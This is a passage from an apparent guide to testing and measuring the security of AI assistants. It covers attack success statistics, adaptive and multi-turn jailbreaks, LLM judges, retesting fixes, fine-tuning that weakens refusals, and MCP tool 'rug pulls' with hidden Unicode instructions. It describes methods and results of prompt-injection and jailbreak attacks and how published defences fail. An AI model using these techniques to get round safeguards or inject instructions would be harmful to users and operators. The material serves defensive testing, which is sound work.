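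Buyers often can't make such comparisons because developers report different things. VentureBeat contrasts OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.5, a single robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, with the 31.5 percent that Anthropic reported for attempts by an adaptive attacker in a browser. Because the two companies measured different attacks on different set-ups, these figures don't show that OpenAI's model is eight times safer, even though subtracting its score from one gives 3.7 percent.

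Two figures from one developer can be just as hard to compare. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a limited coding environment, while in a graphical interface the success rate was 17.8 percent on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th.

The wording of a result can also mislead. In a chart of its browser defences, Anthropic gives a rate of 1.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards against an attacker who has 100 attempts per environment. This is the share of individual attacks that worked, but a hurried reader might take it as the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. If every environment were equally vulnerable, an attacker with 100 attempts would break about 76 percent of them. If all the successes were in a few very weak environments, the attacker might break as few as 1.4 percent. The shop should therefore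 ask its testers to report how many attempts they made and how many succeeded for each test case, because it can't work out those counts from an average.

The scope also has to specify how many wordings to try and how many times to repeat each. With 300 attempts, testers could try 300 wordings once or ten wordings 30 times. If each wording either always works or never does, repeating it adds nothing, so testers will learn far more from trying 300 wordings. If wordings work only occasionally, trying each one once will miss most of those that can work. A sensible compromise is to try many wordings a few times each, then repeat those that succeeded or came close. Testers should report the second round separately, because its wordings were chosen for doing well in the first and will make the assistant look weaker than it is on average.

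### Predicting attempts that nobody has made

No shop can test its assistant as often as attackers and customers will use it, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from smaller samples. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who makes small random changes to a forbidden request, such as shuffling letters or capitalising some of them, and sends new versions until one works. With 10,000 versions of each request, they got harmful answers to 89 percent of requests from GPT-4o and 78 percent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack needs no skill, and each attempt gives the model slightly different text and produces a new randomly sampled response.

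They found that the success rate rose along a fairly regular curve. Each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, the negative logarithm of the success rate shrank by roughly the same factor. Suppose testers break 10 percent of their test cases within 10 attempts and 30 percent within 100. The negative natural logarithms of these rates are 2.30 and 1.20, so the factor is 0.52. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.52 gives 0.63, which corresponds to a success rate of 53 percent within 1,000 attempts. Repeating the calculation gives 72 percent within 10,000.

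This method predicts how many test cases an attacker will break. It allows for differences between cases because it follows the measured curve instead of assuming they all share one rate. It can still fail if the shop's assistant follows a different curve or if some cases can't be broken at all. Two points, as in this example, will always fit a curve perfectly, so testers need several to tell whether the pattern holds. They should also leave their largest runs out of the fit and check whether the curve predicts them.

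*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. A developer may test a few thousand requests before launch and then receive millions. Each request has its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are close to zero, and only the few highest matter. Jones and colleagues measured how the highest probabilities in a sample increased as the sample grew, and used that trend to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Their forecasts worked for sets up to about a thousand times larger than the sample.

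For example, suppose that none of 1,000 ordinary messages to the sample assistant leads to a wrongful refund. If the shop records only a pass or fail for each message, it has nothing to extrapolate from. If it knew that the riskiest message had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a wrongful refund, and that the next few had nearly as high a chance, it could expect some of a million messages to be riskier. Measuring such small probabilities takes many repetitions or access to the model's token probabilities, which a hosting company may not provide.

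The forecast also depends on future messages resembling the tested ones. This is a fair assumption for honest customers whose questions happen to confuse the assistant. But an attacker who discovers a new kind of trick will send messages unlike those in the sample, and trends in the sample can't be used to predict when an attacker will discover one.

### Retesting a fix

Suppose testers report a review that gets the assistant to email a shopper's details to a stranger 10 percent of the time. The shop rewrites the system prompt, and a tester posts the review again. The assistant ignores the review, and the shop closes the finding. But even if the new prompt had no effect, a single retest would pass 90 percent of the time.

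To bring that chance below 5 percent, the tester needs 29 clean retests, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times is about 0.047. Rarer flaws need many more:

| How often the flaw worked before the fix | Chance of passing one retest if nothing changed | Clean retests needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 2% | 98% | 149 |

The tester therefore has to know how often the attack worked before anyone tried to fix the flaw. One success in 20 attempts suggests a rate of 5 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 25 percent. A successful attack is worth repeating perhaps 100 times before the shop changes anything, because the shop may have no way to measure the original rate once the old version is gone.

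Twenty-nine clean retests would make it unlikely that the flaw still works 10 percent of the time, but they would not show that the shop has removed it. If the new prompt had only cut the rate to 2 percent, the assistant would still have about a 56 percent chance of passing all 29 retests. A shop that needs a rate below 1 percent should use the earlier bound, which calls for 299 clean attempts, or move the protection into code.

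Retests in which some attacks still succeed are harder to interpret. If an attack worked in 20 of 200 attempts before a change and 12 of 200 after it, the team may report a 40 percent cut in risk. But if the change had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about one time in six.

Repeating the original wording isn't enough, however many times testers do it, because the shop may have fixed only that wording, for example with a filter that blocks the exact sentence from the test report but lets a paraphrase through. Testers should write new versions of the review after the fix, and the shop's developers shouldn't see them before the retest. Testers should also repeat some ordinary requests to check whether the fix has also stopped legitimate emails.

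### When another model judges the results

Reading thousands of replies is tedious, so testers often use a second language model to classify which attacks succeeded. The second model also makes mistakes, and when few attacks succeed, its false positives can outnumber the real successes.

Suppose the sample assistant gives a harmful answer in 2 percent of attempts. The judge detects 80 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 attempts:

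- 20 answers are harmful, of which the judge flags 16 and misses 4;
- 980 are harmless, of which it flags about 29.

The judge has flagged about 45 answers, about two thirds of them harmless. If the testers report this count directly, the attack success rate will be 4.5 percent, more than twice the true figure. The manager may then approve a costly change because of attacks that never worked. The count also misses four successful attacks among the answers the judge did not flag.

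Repeated attempts make this worse if testers count a case as broken whenever the judge flags any of its attempts. With a 3 percent false alarm rate and 25 attempts per case, the judge would flag about 53 percent of cases even if the assistant never gave a harmful answer. A team that increases its attempts from 1 to 25 without checking the judge could wrongly attribute the extra flagged cases to the attacker's persistence.

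A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to such errors. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a tool for automated security tests and uses it to try 25 jailbreak cases on nine language models, all of which proved vulnerable to some degree. The tool's judge, another language model, was right 92 percent of the time. That may be accurate enough to find models that often fail, but it would be poor for measuring rare failures. If a judge were right about 92 percent of both harmful and harmless answers, and 2 percent of answers were harmful, about four out of five flagged answers would be false alarms. With the same answers, a judge that never flagged anything would be right 98 percent of the time but would miss every harmful answer.

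Lempinen and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends using language models and people together as judges. The shop could do this by having a person read every flagged answer, which in the example means 45 answers instead of 1,000. This would remove the false alarms but not catch the four misses. Reading 100 of the unflagged answers at random would have only about a 36 percent chance of finding even one of them.

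Testers can measure misses more efficiently by giving the judge answers that people have already labelled. They might give it 50 harmful answers and 200 harmless ones, without saying which is which. If it flags 40 of the harmful answers and 6 of the harmless ones, its detection rate is about 80 percent and its false alarm rate about 3 percent. They can then correct the flagged share with this formula:

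true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, that is (4.54 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3), or 2 percent. When the true rate is low, a small error in the false alarm rate can change the corrected result a lot. If the real false alarm rate were 4 percent rather than 3, the same flagged share would mean a true rate of only 0.7 percent. The labelled answers should also resemble the ones in the test, since a judge that recognises crude insults may miss a polite reply containing Bob's address.

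Attacks that end in an action often need no such judge, because a short program can check the refund ledger and the outgoing mail. In Anthropic's browser test, a program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. These programs can also have mistakes, so testers should first carry out one harmful action by hand and confirm that the program detects it. Language models are still useful for judging what can't be read from a log, such as whether a reply misled the customer.

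### Checks that don't need repetition

A team that repeats every model test may also start repeating tests of the ordinary software around the model, such as the code that checks logins, validates input and limits the number of requests. Bahmad points out that this software still behaves predictably, so NVISO's article keeps traditional testing for it.

The shop would learn almost nothing more from sending the request for Bob's order 299 times than from sending it once. Testers learn more by changing the request, for example to a refund of exactly $200, an order that Eve has already cancelled, or an order that belongs to an account she has closed. They can also read the code, which may show that the check covers every order, while no number of attempts could establish a similar guarantee for the model's behaviour.

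A few of these checks need more than one request for reasons unrelated to the model's randomness. To test a limit of ten messages a minute, a tester has to send eleven within a minute. Two refund requests that arrive at the same moment may both pass because the code checks each one before the other is recorded in the ledger, and testers may need many tries to get the timing right.

Two controls with the same name can need different tests. An "input filter" that looks for a fixed list of characters needs only one attempt per character. One that uses a language model to flag suspicious messages can miss a reworded attack or give different results for the same message, so testers should measure it with varied wordings and repeated attempts, as they would the assistant itself.

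## Assuming too weak an attacker

Testers who vary their wordings still have to decide which attacker to imitate. A scope defines an attacker even if nobody describes one, because the accounts, prompts and hours that testers receive determine what that attacker knows, what they can write to and whether they can learn from failed attempts.

A reasonable-sounding description of an attacker can understate what the attacker can do. The shop's manager asked about a stranger who has only posted a product review. Testers who take that literally will post the review, have a dummy shopper ask about the product and check the outgoing mail. But anyone can chat with the assistant, so the stranger can open an account, ask about the product and see what the assistant does with the review. If the assistant ignores the text, the stranger can edit the review and ask again, and may have tried thirty versions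 before a real shopper asks.

### What a fixed list measures

Suppose the shop adds a filter for injected instructions, and its testers run 200 published attack prompts, all of which the filter stops. By the earlier bound, the success rate is below about 1.5 percent, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same collection. Attackers don't choose prompts at random, and after one is blocked, they write another that looks less like it. The filter's developer may also have trained it on the published prompts, in which case the test partly measures how well it memorized them.

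*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes some text, scores how close it came to working, selects the best attempts and uses them to write the next ones. A person can do this by hand, or software can use one language model to write the attacks and another to score them.

CAISI measured the effect of a stronger attacker in the same AgentDojo work that compared one attempt with 25. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the version before it, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the simulated office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time on office tasks they had not used to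 develop it. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know a target's set-up in detail.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 are far lower than this 81 percent, which came from a 2024 model, but newer studies keep finding a large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks on the same system.

### Twelve defences tested again

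Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included extra instructions in the prompt, training the model on examples of attacks, filters on its input or output, and checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

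The results for two models on AgentDojo, with no defence and with four of the 12 defences, show that a buyer may learn little from a fixed attack. The fixed attack was a standard template. The adaptive attacker was a program that could make up to 800 tries in each scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
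| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Marks that separate trusted text from the rest (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| A filter for injected instructions (PIGuard) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Running the agent twice and comparing its tool calls (MELON) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A shop that added any of these four defences to that model and then ran the template would see every attack fail, and might credit the defence. Against the adaptive attacker, Spotlighting did make a difference, cutting the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent, which is useful but far from zero. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39 percent of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 percent without it, so the filter was probably blocking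 much that wasn't an attack.

In the adaptive columns, a scenario counts as broken if any of the 800 tries succeeded, so persistence alone may explain part of the rise. Persistence is less of a concern in CAISI's test, because its team had finished learning before it reached the scored tasks. Still, the program in the adaptive tests rarely needed all 800 tries. When it succeeded against an undefended model, it typically took 13 tries on Gemini and 58 on GPT-5 Mini.

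Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants collectively broke all 29 scenarios that both they and the program attacked, while the program broke 69 percent. This compares the combined results of many people with a single run of the program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program. A company that hires one tester therefore shouldn't expect to match the group's combined results.

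The participants didn't know which defence they faced, or whether there was one, though knowing can help an attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the program succeeded 76 percent of the time with no information about the defence and 95 percent once it had the published description and code. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend telling human testers how the defences work. Testers also charge by the day, so telling them saves the shop from paying for a day of guesswork that a patient attacker may be able to do for free.

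### How much effort counts as adaptive

Papers from 2026 confirm the gap but differ on its size. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attacker designed to need few resources. On the older model GPT-4o mini, PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28 percent of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks on a small model succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against PIGuard, MELON and a third defence, which had all looked strong against fixed attacks. Both figures are well below most of those in the table. The models and the attackers' effort both differ between studies. The word "adaptive" in a scope therefore means little unless the scope also states the number of tries, the hours and the tools.

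An attacker's tools include the model that writes the attacks. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) ran the same automated search for a single text that would work across many tasks, using either GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5-mini to write the attacks. Against an agent running on GPT-5, the texts written by GPT-5-mini succeeded 0.4 percent of the time, and those written by GPT-5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. Testers who save money on the attacking model could therefore report that an assistant is much safer than a better-equipped attacker would find it. Even the 4.7 percent figure understates what a persistent attacker can do, because for 30 percent of the 80 combinations of user task and attack, at least one of four separate searches succeeded.

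Full access to a model's internals helped attackers less than one might expect. Hofer and colleagues compared two attackers on a small open model. One could use the model's internal calculations to choose its next change, while the other saw only replies and tool calls. The first succeeded 24 percent of the time and the second 45 percent. They attribute this to the first method being unstable on a reasonable computing budget, so a better method might reverse the result. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), a defence held in 26 of 30 scenarios against both kinds of attacker, but with so few scenarios the true rates could differ considerably. The shop can't give testers the internals of a rented model anyway, but it can easily give them the replies, the tool log and permission to try again, which on this evidence are more useful.

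An adaptive test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write attacks, refusals at first spoiled about 47 percent of its results, and it sometimes included a warning to the target that the text was malicious. In *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way to train agents to resist prompt injection, the automated attacker got no signal from which it could improve. The paper therefore doesn't count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. More reports should do the same. A practical check is to run the same attacker on an undefended copy of the system first. If it can't break that copy either, its failure against the defended version is very little evidence that the defence works.

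Some defences may withstand adaptive attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls from outside the model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent. A hand-written adaptive attack did no better, but it may just have been a poor attack, since it did worse than the standard one in every run. Progent also halved the share of office tasks that the agent completed. *AutoDojo* likewise found that some defences built into the surrounding system kept working against its adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues left out one group of such defences, in which the agent fixes its steps before it reads any outside text, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only some jobs. The sample assistant, for example, often has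 to read a customer's ticket before it knows what to do.

### Attacks written for another model

An attacker who can't practise on the target may practise on something similar. Hofer and colleagues took attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them on seven others without changes:

| Target | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Larger Qwen models | 22 to 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up to 7.7% |
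| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% |

The attacks were somewhat less effective on other models in the same family and mostly failed on models outside it. But they were all developed on one small model, with the method that uses the model's internals and produces near-nonsense strings. Attacks written in ordinary language may transfer better.

People wrote the attacks in the public competition described earlier, and those that broke strong models worked on other models far more often than those that broke weak ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and only 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

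They also tried their collection of 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not among the models originally attacked. The attacks worked 16 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new model may well be more resistant, but the comparison is biased in its favour because the collection included attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. Any organisation that upgrades its model and reruns its old attacks will have the same problem.

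Even if attacks don't transfer between models, the sample assistant is less protected than it seems, because an attacker can rent the same hosted model as the shop. They would still have to guess the system prompt and the tools. CAISI's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried over to other environments, but on GPT-5 the success rate of the reusable attacks by Hofer and colleagues fell to zero in the travel environment, which they had kept out of the practice set. It is therefore still unclear how much an attacker gains against stronger models by practising on a copy that differs from the real assistant. The scope could give testers a week on a bare copy of the model and a week on the assistant itself, so that they can compare what they find.

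### Longer conversations

In Include Security's example, a chatbot refused Eve's first message but revealed Bob's token in response to her second. The chatbot would have passed a test that ended at the first refusal.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) showed that testing only with automated attacks can make defences look stronger than they are. Experts tried to jailbreak models protected by four defences, chatting with them as an ordinary user would, and succeeded much more often than six automated attacks did. The 537 successful conversations published with the paper contain an average of about five attacker messages each. Most automated attacks at the time used a single message, so the comparison varied both the type of attacker and the number of messages, and some of the difference may be due to human skill.

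*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) tested the effect of format by giving models the same requests either in one message or spread over several. The average success rate was similar, at 21.0 percent for one message and 24.1 percent for several, but different requests succeeded. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent of the successful attacks worked only when spread over several messages. For GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several messages also worked in one, and a third of the successful attacks worked only in one. Testing only with several messages would therefore also have missed attacks.

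The differences are much larger when the attacker can respond to what the model says. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang and Conley (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, attacks over several turns succeeded between 26 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the model, two to ten times the rate for single messages.

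In May 2026 the same two researchers published results for 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.2 percent with single messages to 11.2 percent in conversations, for GPT-5.4 from 2.7 to 24.7 percent, and for Gemini 3 Pro from 18.1 to 73.4 percent. The rates for three Amazon models fell, one of them by almost 35 points. Switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations by 45 points, so the scope should record that setting along with the temperature.

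Cisco has a commercial interest in such findings, and it tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. It also used different sets of attacks for single messages and conversations, which might explain some of the gaps, including Amazon's. *MultiBreak* (2026), a research benchmark, made a closer comparison by using the same harmful goals for both, and also found that conversations exposed more failures.

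These studies all concern forbidden content, so the shop can't take a refund rate from them, but it can copy their method. Testers should be free to reply to a refusal, change the subject and return to the request, for perhaps ten messages. They should count each conversation as one attempt. If 10 of 100 ten-message conversations end in a wrongful refund, the attack success rate is 10 percent. Dividing by the 1,000 messages would make it look like 1 percent.

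### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, and they left it to others to study how hard that was. The difficulty matters to a shop that caps refunds at $200. Few thieves will spend a week on one refund, and those who would may find an easier way in. Carroll and Curry, for example, tried prompt injection on McHire without success, then guessed a password. A shop that spends its whole budget on an expert attacking the model will have no money left to check the staff login. A threat model, which describes the likely attackers and what they want, can help the shop divide its budget. Even Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having against unskilled attackers.

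But a realistic attacker can still be adaptive. Sending 58 messages takes an afternoon, and once one person finds a text that works, others can copy it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which covers defences meant to stop rivals from training a model on another model's answers, suggests a sensible compromise. It recommends basing the attacker's budget on what real attackers can do, and then using all of it. In its experiments, the same defence looked effective or ineffective depending on how fully the attacker used the access allowed.

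For the sample assistant, the scope might describe a customer with three accounts who knows which model the shop rents and how its filter works, but can't see the code. This person can post reviews, send emails and chat for up to ten messages at a time, and has 40 hours to revise failed attacks. The shop's usual limits on messages and accounts stay on because they would also slow a real attacker. If the testers constantly hit these limits, they can repeat part of the work with the limits off and report those results separately.

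## Testing once and treating the result as lasting

Suppose the testers spend their 40 hours in January trying to make the sample assistant send a wrongful email or issue a wrongful refund, and never succeed. The shop's manager still cites their report in July. The result applies only to the configuration they attacked, which was one model version with one system prompt, document collection, and set of tools and permissions. The shop adds a batch of tickets to the archive every week, changes a tool every month, and moves to a new model version every quarter. That makes 26 + 6 + 2 = 34 changes in the six months after the test, or about one every five days.

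Most of these changes will do no harm, but if each had an independent 1 percent chance of creating a serious vulnerability, the chance of at least one after 34 changes would be about 29 percent. The count of 34 is also too low, because it leaves out the reviews and emails that arrive every day and any changes suppliers make without telling the shop. Two or three changes would fall within a two-week test, so the shop should freeze the configuration during the test, or at least tell the testers what changed and when.

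### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using two models that are now old. They fine-tuned each model for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and then sent it 330 harmful requests. The share of replies that got the worst harmfulness score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

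Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, repeated the idea with newer models and data closer to the shop's use. They trained models on harmless examples of agents browsing the web or writing code, then gave them harmful tasks of the same kind:

| Model and type of task | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
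|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Llama and Gemini refused much less often after fine-tuning. In the web test, every refusal by the original Llama model began with "I cannot", and fine-tuning made the model far more likely to begin with an action instead. Qwen refused more often than before but completed four times as many harmful tasks, probably because it had become better at finishing tasks of any kind. The shop would lose the same money whether a model refused less or became more capable, but a tester who counted only refusals would have reported that Qwen had become safer.

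Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always leave a model less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models on such data and found that harmful replies generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then declined. After five passes, both of the 8-billion-parameter models were back near their starting level. An earlier study by an overlapping team, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found no such recovery. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to Llama-3.1-8B from training on school maths problems, the same model and problems that Vishnubhotla and colleagues used. Because the studies differ in their training settings and tests, the shop can't use them to predict the effect of its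 own fine-tuning and has to repeat its tests on each fine-tuned version before release.

### Updates by the provider

An organization that never fine-tunes its model can still receive a different one. In May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected requests for the March preview to it, even though the March version had its date in its name. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a customer complained that Google had made the change silently and disrupted work built around the old version. According to the post's updated title, Google replied formally eight days later.

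Google had mentioned the redirection when it launched the new version. Another forum thread, *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), quotes the announcement, which told customers that "no action is required to use the improved model". But customers relying on a security test did need to act, because the test covered the March model. The person who started the thread thought that Google had switched the redirection on and then off again, and checked by reading the version label in the raw responses. The shop can log that label with every reply with little effort.

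A model can change while its label stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to watch for unannounced changes by requesting a single token every hour and recording the probabilities the model gave. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 hosted models from 10 providers and found 37 suspected changes affecting 29 models. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which a customer might expect to stay the same because the files are public. The changes remain suspected because the providers didn't confirm them. Two providers declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

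A provider can also change a product's behaviour without changing the model. In *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, an opinion column in favour of running models on one's own hardware, Panin (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of complaints about its coding agent in April 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be brief. The complaints were about the quality of the agent's work, so they don't show that attacks became easier, but Cisco's results for Grok 4.1 Fast suggest that the reasoning setting can also affect security. Moving a model to another host can change its behaviour too, since *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) found that nominally the same model can behave differently across providers.

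### Tools that change after approval

When the shop connects the courier's MCP server, an employee reads the tool descriptions and approves them. In later sessions, the shop's software requests the list of tools again, and the server can return different text. *ETDI* (2025), which proposes signed tool definitions as a defence, calls a malicious change of this kind a "rug pull". In its example, a user approves a tool that sets a daily wallpaper. The supplier later makes the tool search the user's documents for financial data but keeps the name "Daily Wallpaper v1.0", so the user is not asked to approve it again.

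*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduces the change within a single session. The first request for the tool list returned a harmless description of a tool that lists files. The second returned the same tool with an added instruction, and nothing in the protocol signalled a difference. The paper also shows that instructions can be hidden in characters that an approval screen doesn't display but the model still receives, so even an employee who reads every description can miss them.

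The underlying mistake is to approve a name instead of the contents behind it. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval* identifies this mistake in MCPoison, a published flaw that let an attacker replace the command that starts an already approved server. The fix was to ask for approval again after any change, even one added space. The shop can do the same by storing a hash of everything it approved. A hash is a short string computed from the text, and it changes if the text does. If the hash no longer matches, the software blocks the tool until someone has read the new version.

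A hash of a tool's description can't detect a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stays the same. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses even though the researchers had fixed the version numbers. They propose recording a tool's answers to a set of test inputs when approving it and comparing them with later answers. In a trial where altered tools had corrupted 15 of an agent's 16 tasks, this check cut the number to 9. The check can't detect a courier's tool that returns the right delivery date while copying the customer's address elsewhere.

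Estimates of how often tools change depend on what is counted. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and latest releases of 515 servers and found that developers had modified or withdrawn 54.6 percent of the original tools. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked entries in the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers, and found that only 11.9 percent changed within 30 days. Those entries contain a short summary of each server but not the tool descriptions that the model reads. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found 370 servers in the same registry that had moved to a different host while keeping their name, about 4 percent of the registry's servers with more than one version.

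Most of these changes are probably ordinary maintenance. As of April 2026, the security vendor PolicyLayer (2026) had found no confirmed rug pull with named victims. The malicious server that Pillar Security discovered suggests that attackers have at least tried the method.

### Which tests to repeat

SC Media recommends repeating the tests that a particular change affects, and gives the example of a document search that passed its tests and then gained three new document stores and two outside services in six months. Nobody had checked whether the access rules still held. For the sample assistant, the shop could use a list like this:

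| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that usually still hold |
|---|---|---|
| A new batch of tickets | Planted-ticket tests on the topics in the batch | Web tests and the hostile stand-in's requests |
| A new document source, or new access rights | All checks on who can retrieve what, and hidden instructions in that source | Web tests of unrelated pages |
| The system prompt | Every test that used the real model, including ordinary requests | Web tests and the stand-in's requests |
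| A tool's description | Tests of every tool with the real model, which reads all the descriptions together | The stand-in's requests |
| A tool's code or permissions | The stand-in's requests to that tool, and every input that could trigger it | Counts of jailbreaks |
| The model version, fine-tuning, temperature or reasoning setting | Every test that used the real model | Web tests and the stand-in's requests |
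| The login, staff console or filters | Web tests of that code, and a request followed from chat to console | Tests of the model alone |

Repeating all 240 attempts from the table of twelve pairs after each of the 34 changes would take 8,160 attempts. A new batch of tickets affects only the three pairs that start with a ticket, which take 60 attempts. A change to one tool's code affects the four pairs that end in that tool, or 80 attempts, and a new model affects all 240. Repeating only the affected attempts over the six months would take 26 × 60 + 6 × 80 + 2 × 240 = 2,520 attempts, less than a third as many. If the monthly changes also alter the tools' descriptions, the total rises to 3,480.

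The shop shouldn't add the weekly results together. After 26 clean weeks it will have made 520 attempts on each ticket pair, but only the last 20 could have revealed a flaw that arrived with the latest batch.

The shop needs a different trigger for changes it can't see. A daily run of 50 harmless prompts can show when the model's answers move outside their normal range, and hashes can show when tool descriptions change. The shop should check the hash of every connector, not just those that change often. Bharti found that re-auditing the 5 percent of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Bharti therefore recommends checking a description as soon as its hash changes and periodically checking everything.

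### Records for a later comparison

Suppose attacks succeed in 12 of 300 attempts in January and 24 of 300 in July. The assistant may have become weaker, or the testers may have measured it differently. To tell which, they need these records from January:

- the date, the provider, the model version requested and the version label returned;
- the temperature, the reasoning setting and the limit on reply length;
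- the full system prompt, tool descriptions and permissions, and a copy of the test archive;
- the exact text of every attack, and every reply and tool call, including those from failed attempts;
- the scoring rules, with the version and prompt of any model that judged the replies;
- the random seed, where the provider offers one.

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices a program makes, and the seed used in training can affect the finished model. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the same data with the same settings but five different seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73 percent of harmful requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. If the shop fine-tuned its model again and saw a rise of that size, the new tickets might not have caused it.

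Judges can drift as well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained one model on multiple-choice questions until it answered harmful requests with single letters, and their automated judge labelled many of those meaningless replies unsafe. If the shop's judge is a hosted model, its provider may have updated it since January. Testers can check by having July's judge score the replies saved in January. If it counts 22 successes where January's judge counted 12, most of the apparent decline comes from the judge. When the shop plans a model change itself, it can avoid much of this trouble by testing the old and new versions on the same day, before the old one becomes unavailable.

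### Automated suites and expert testers

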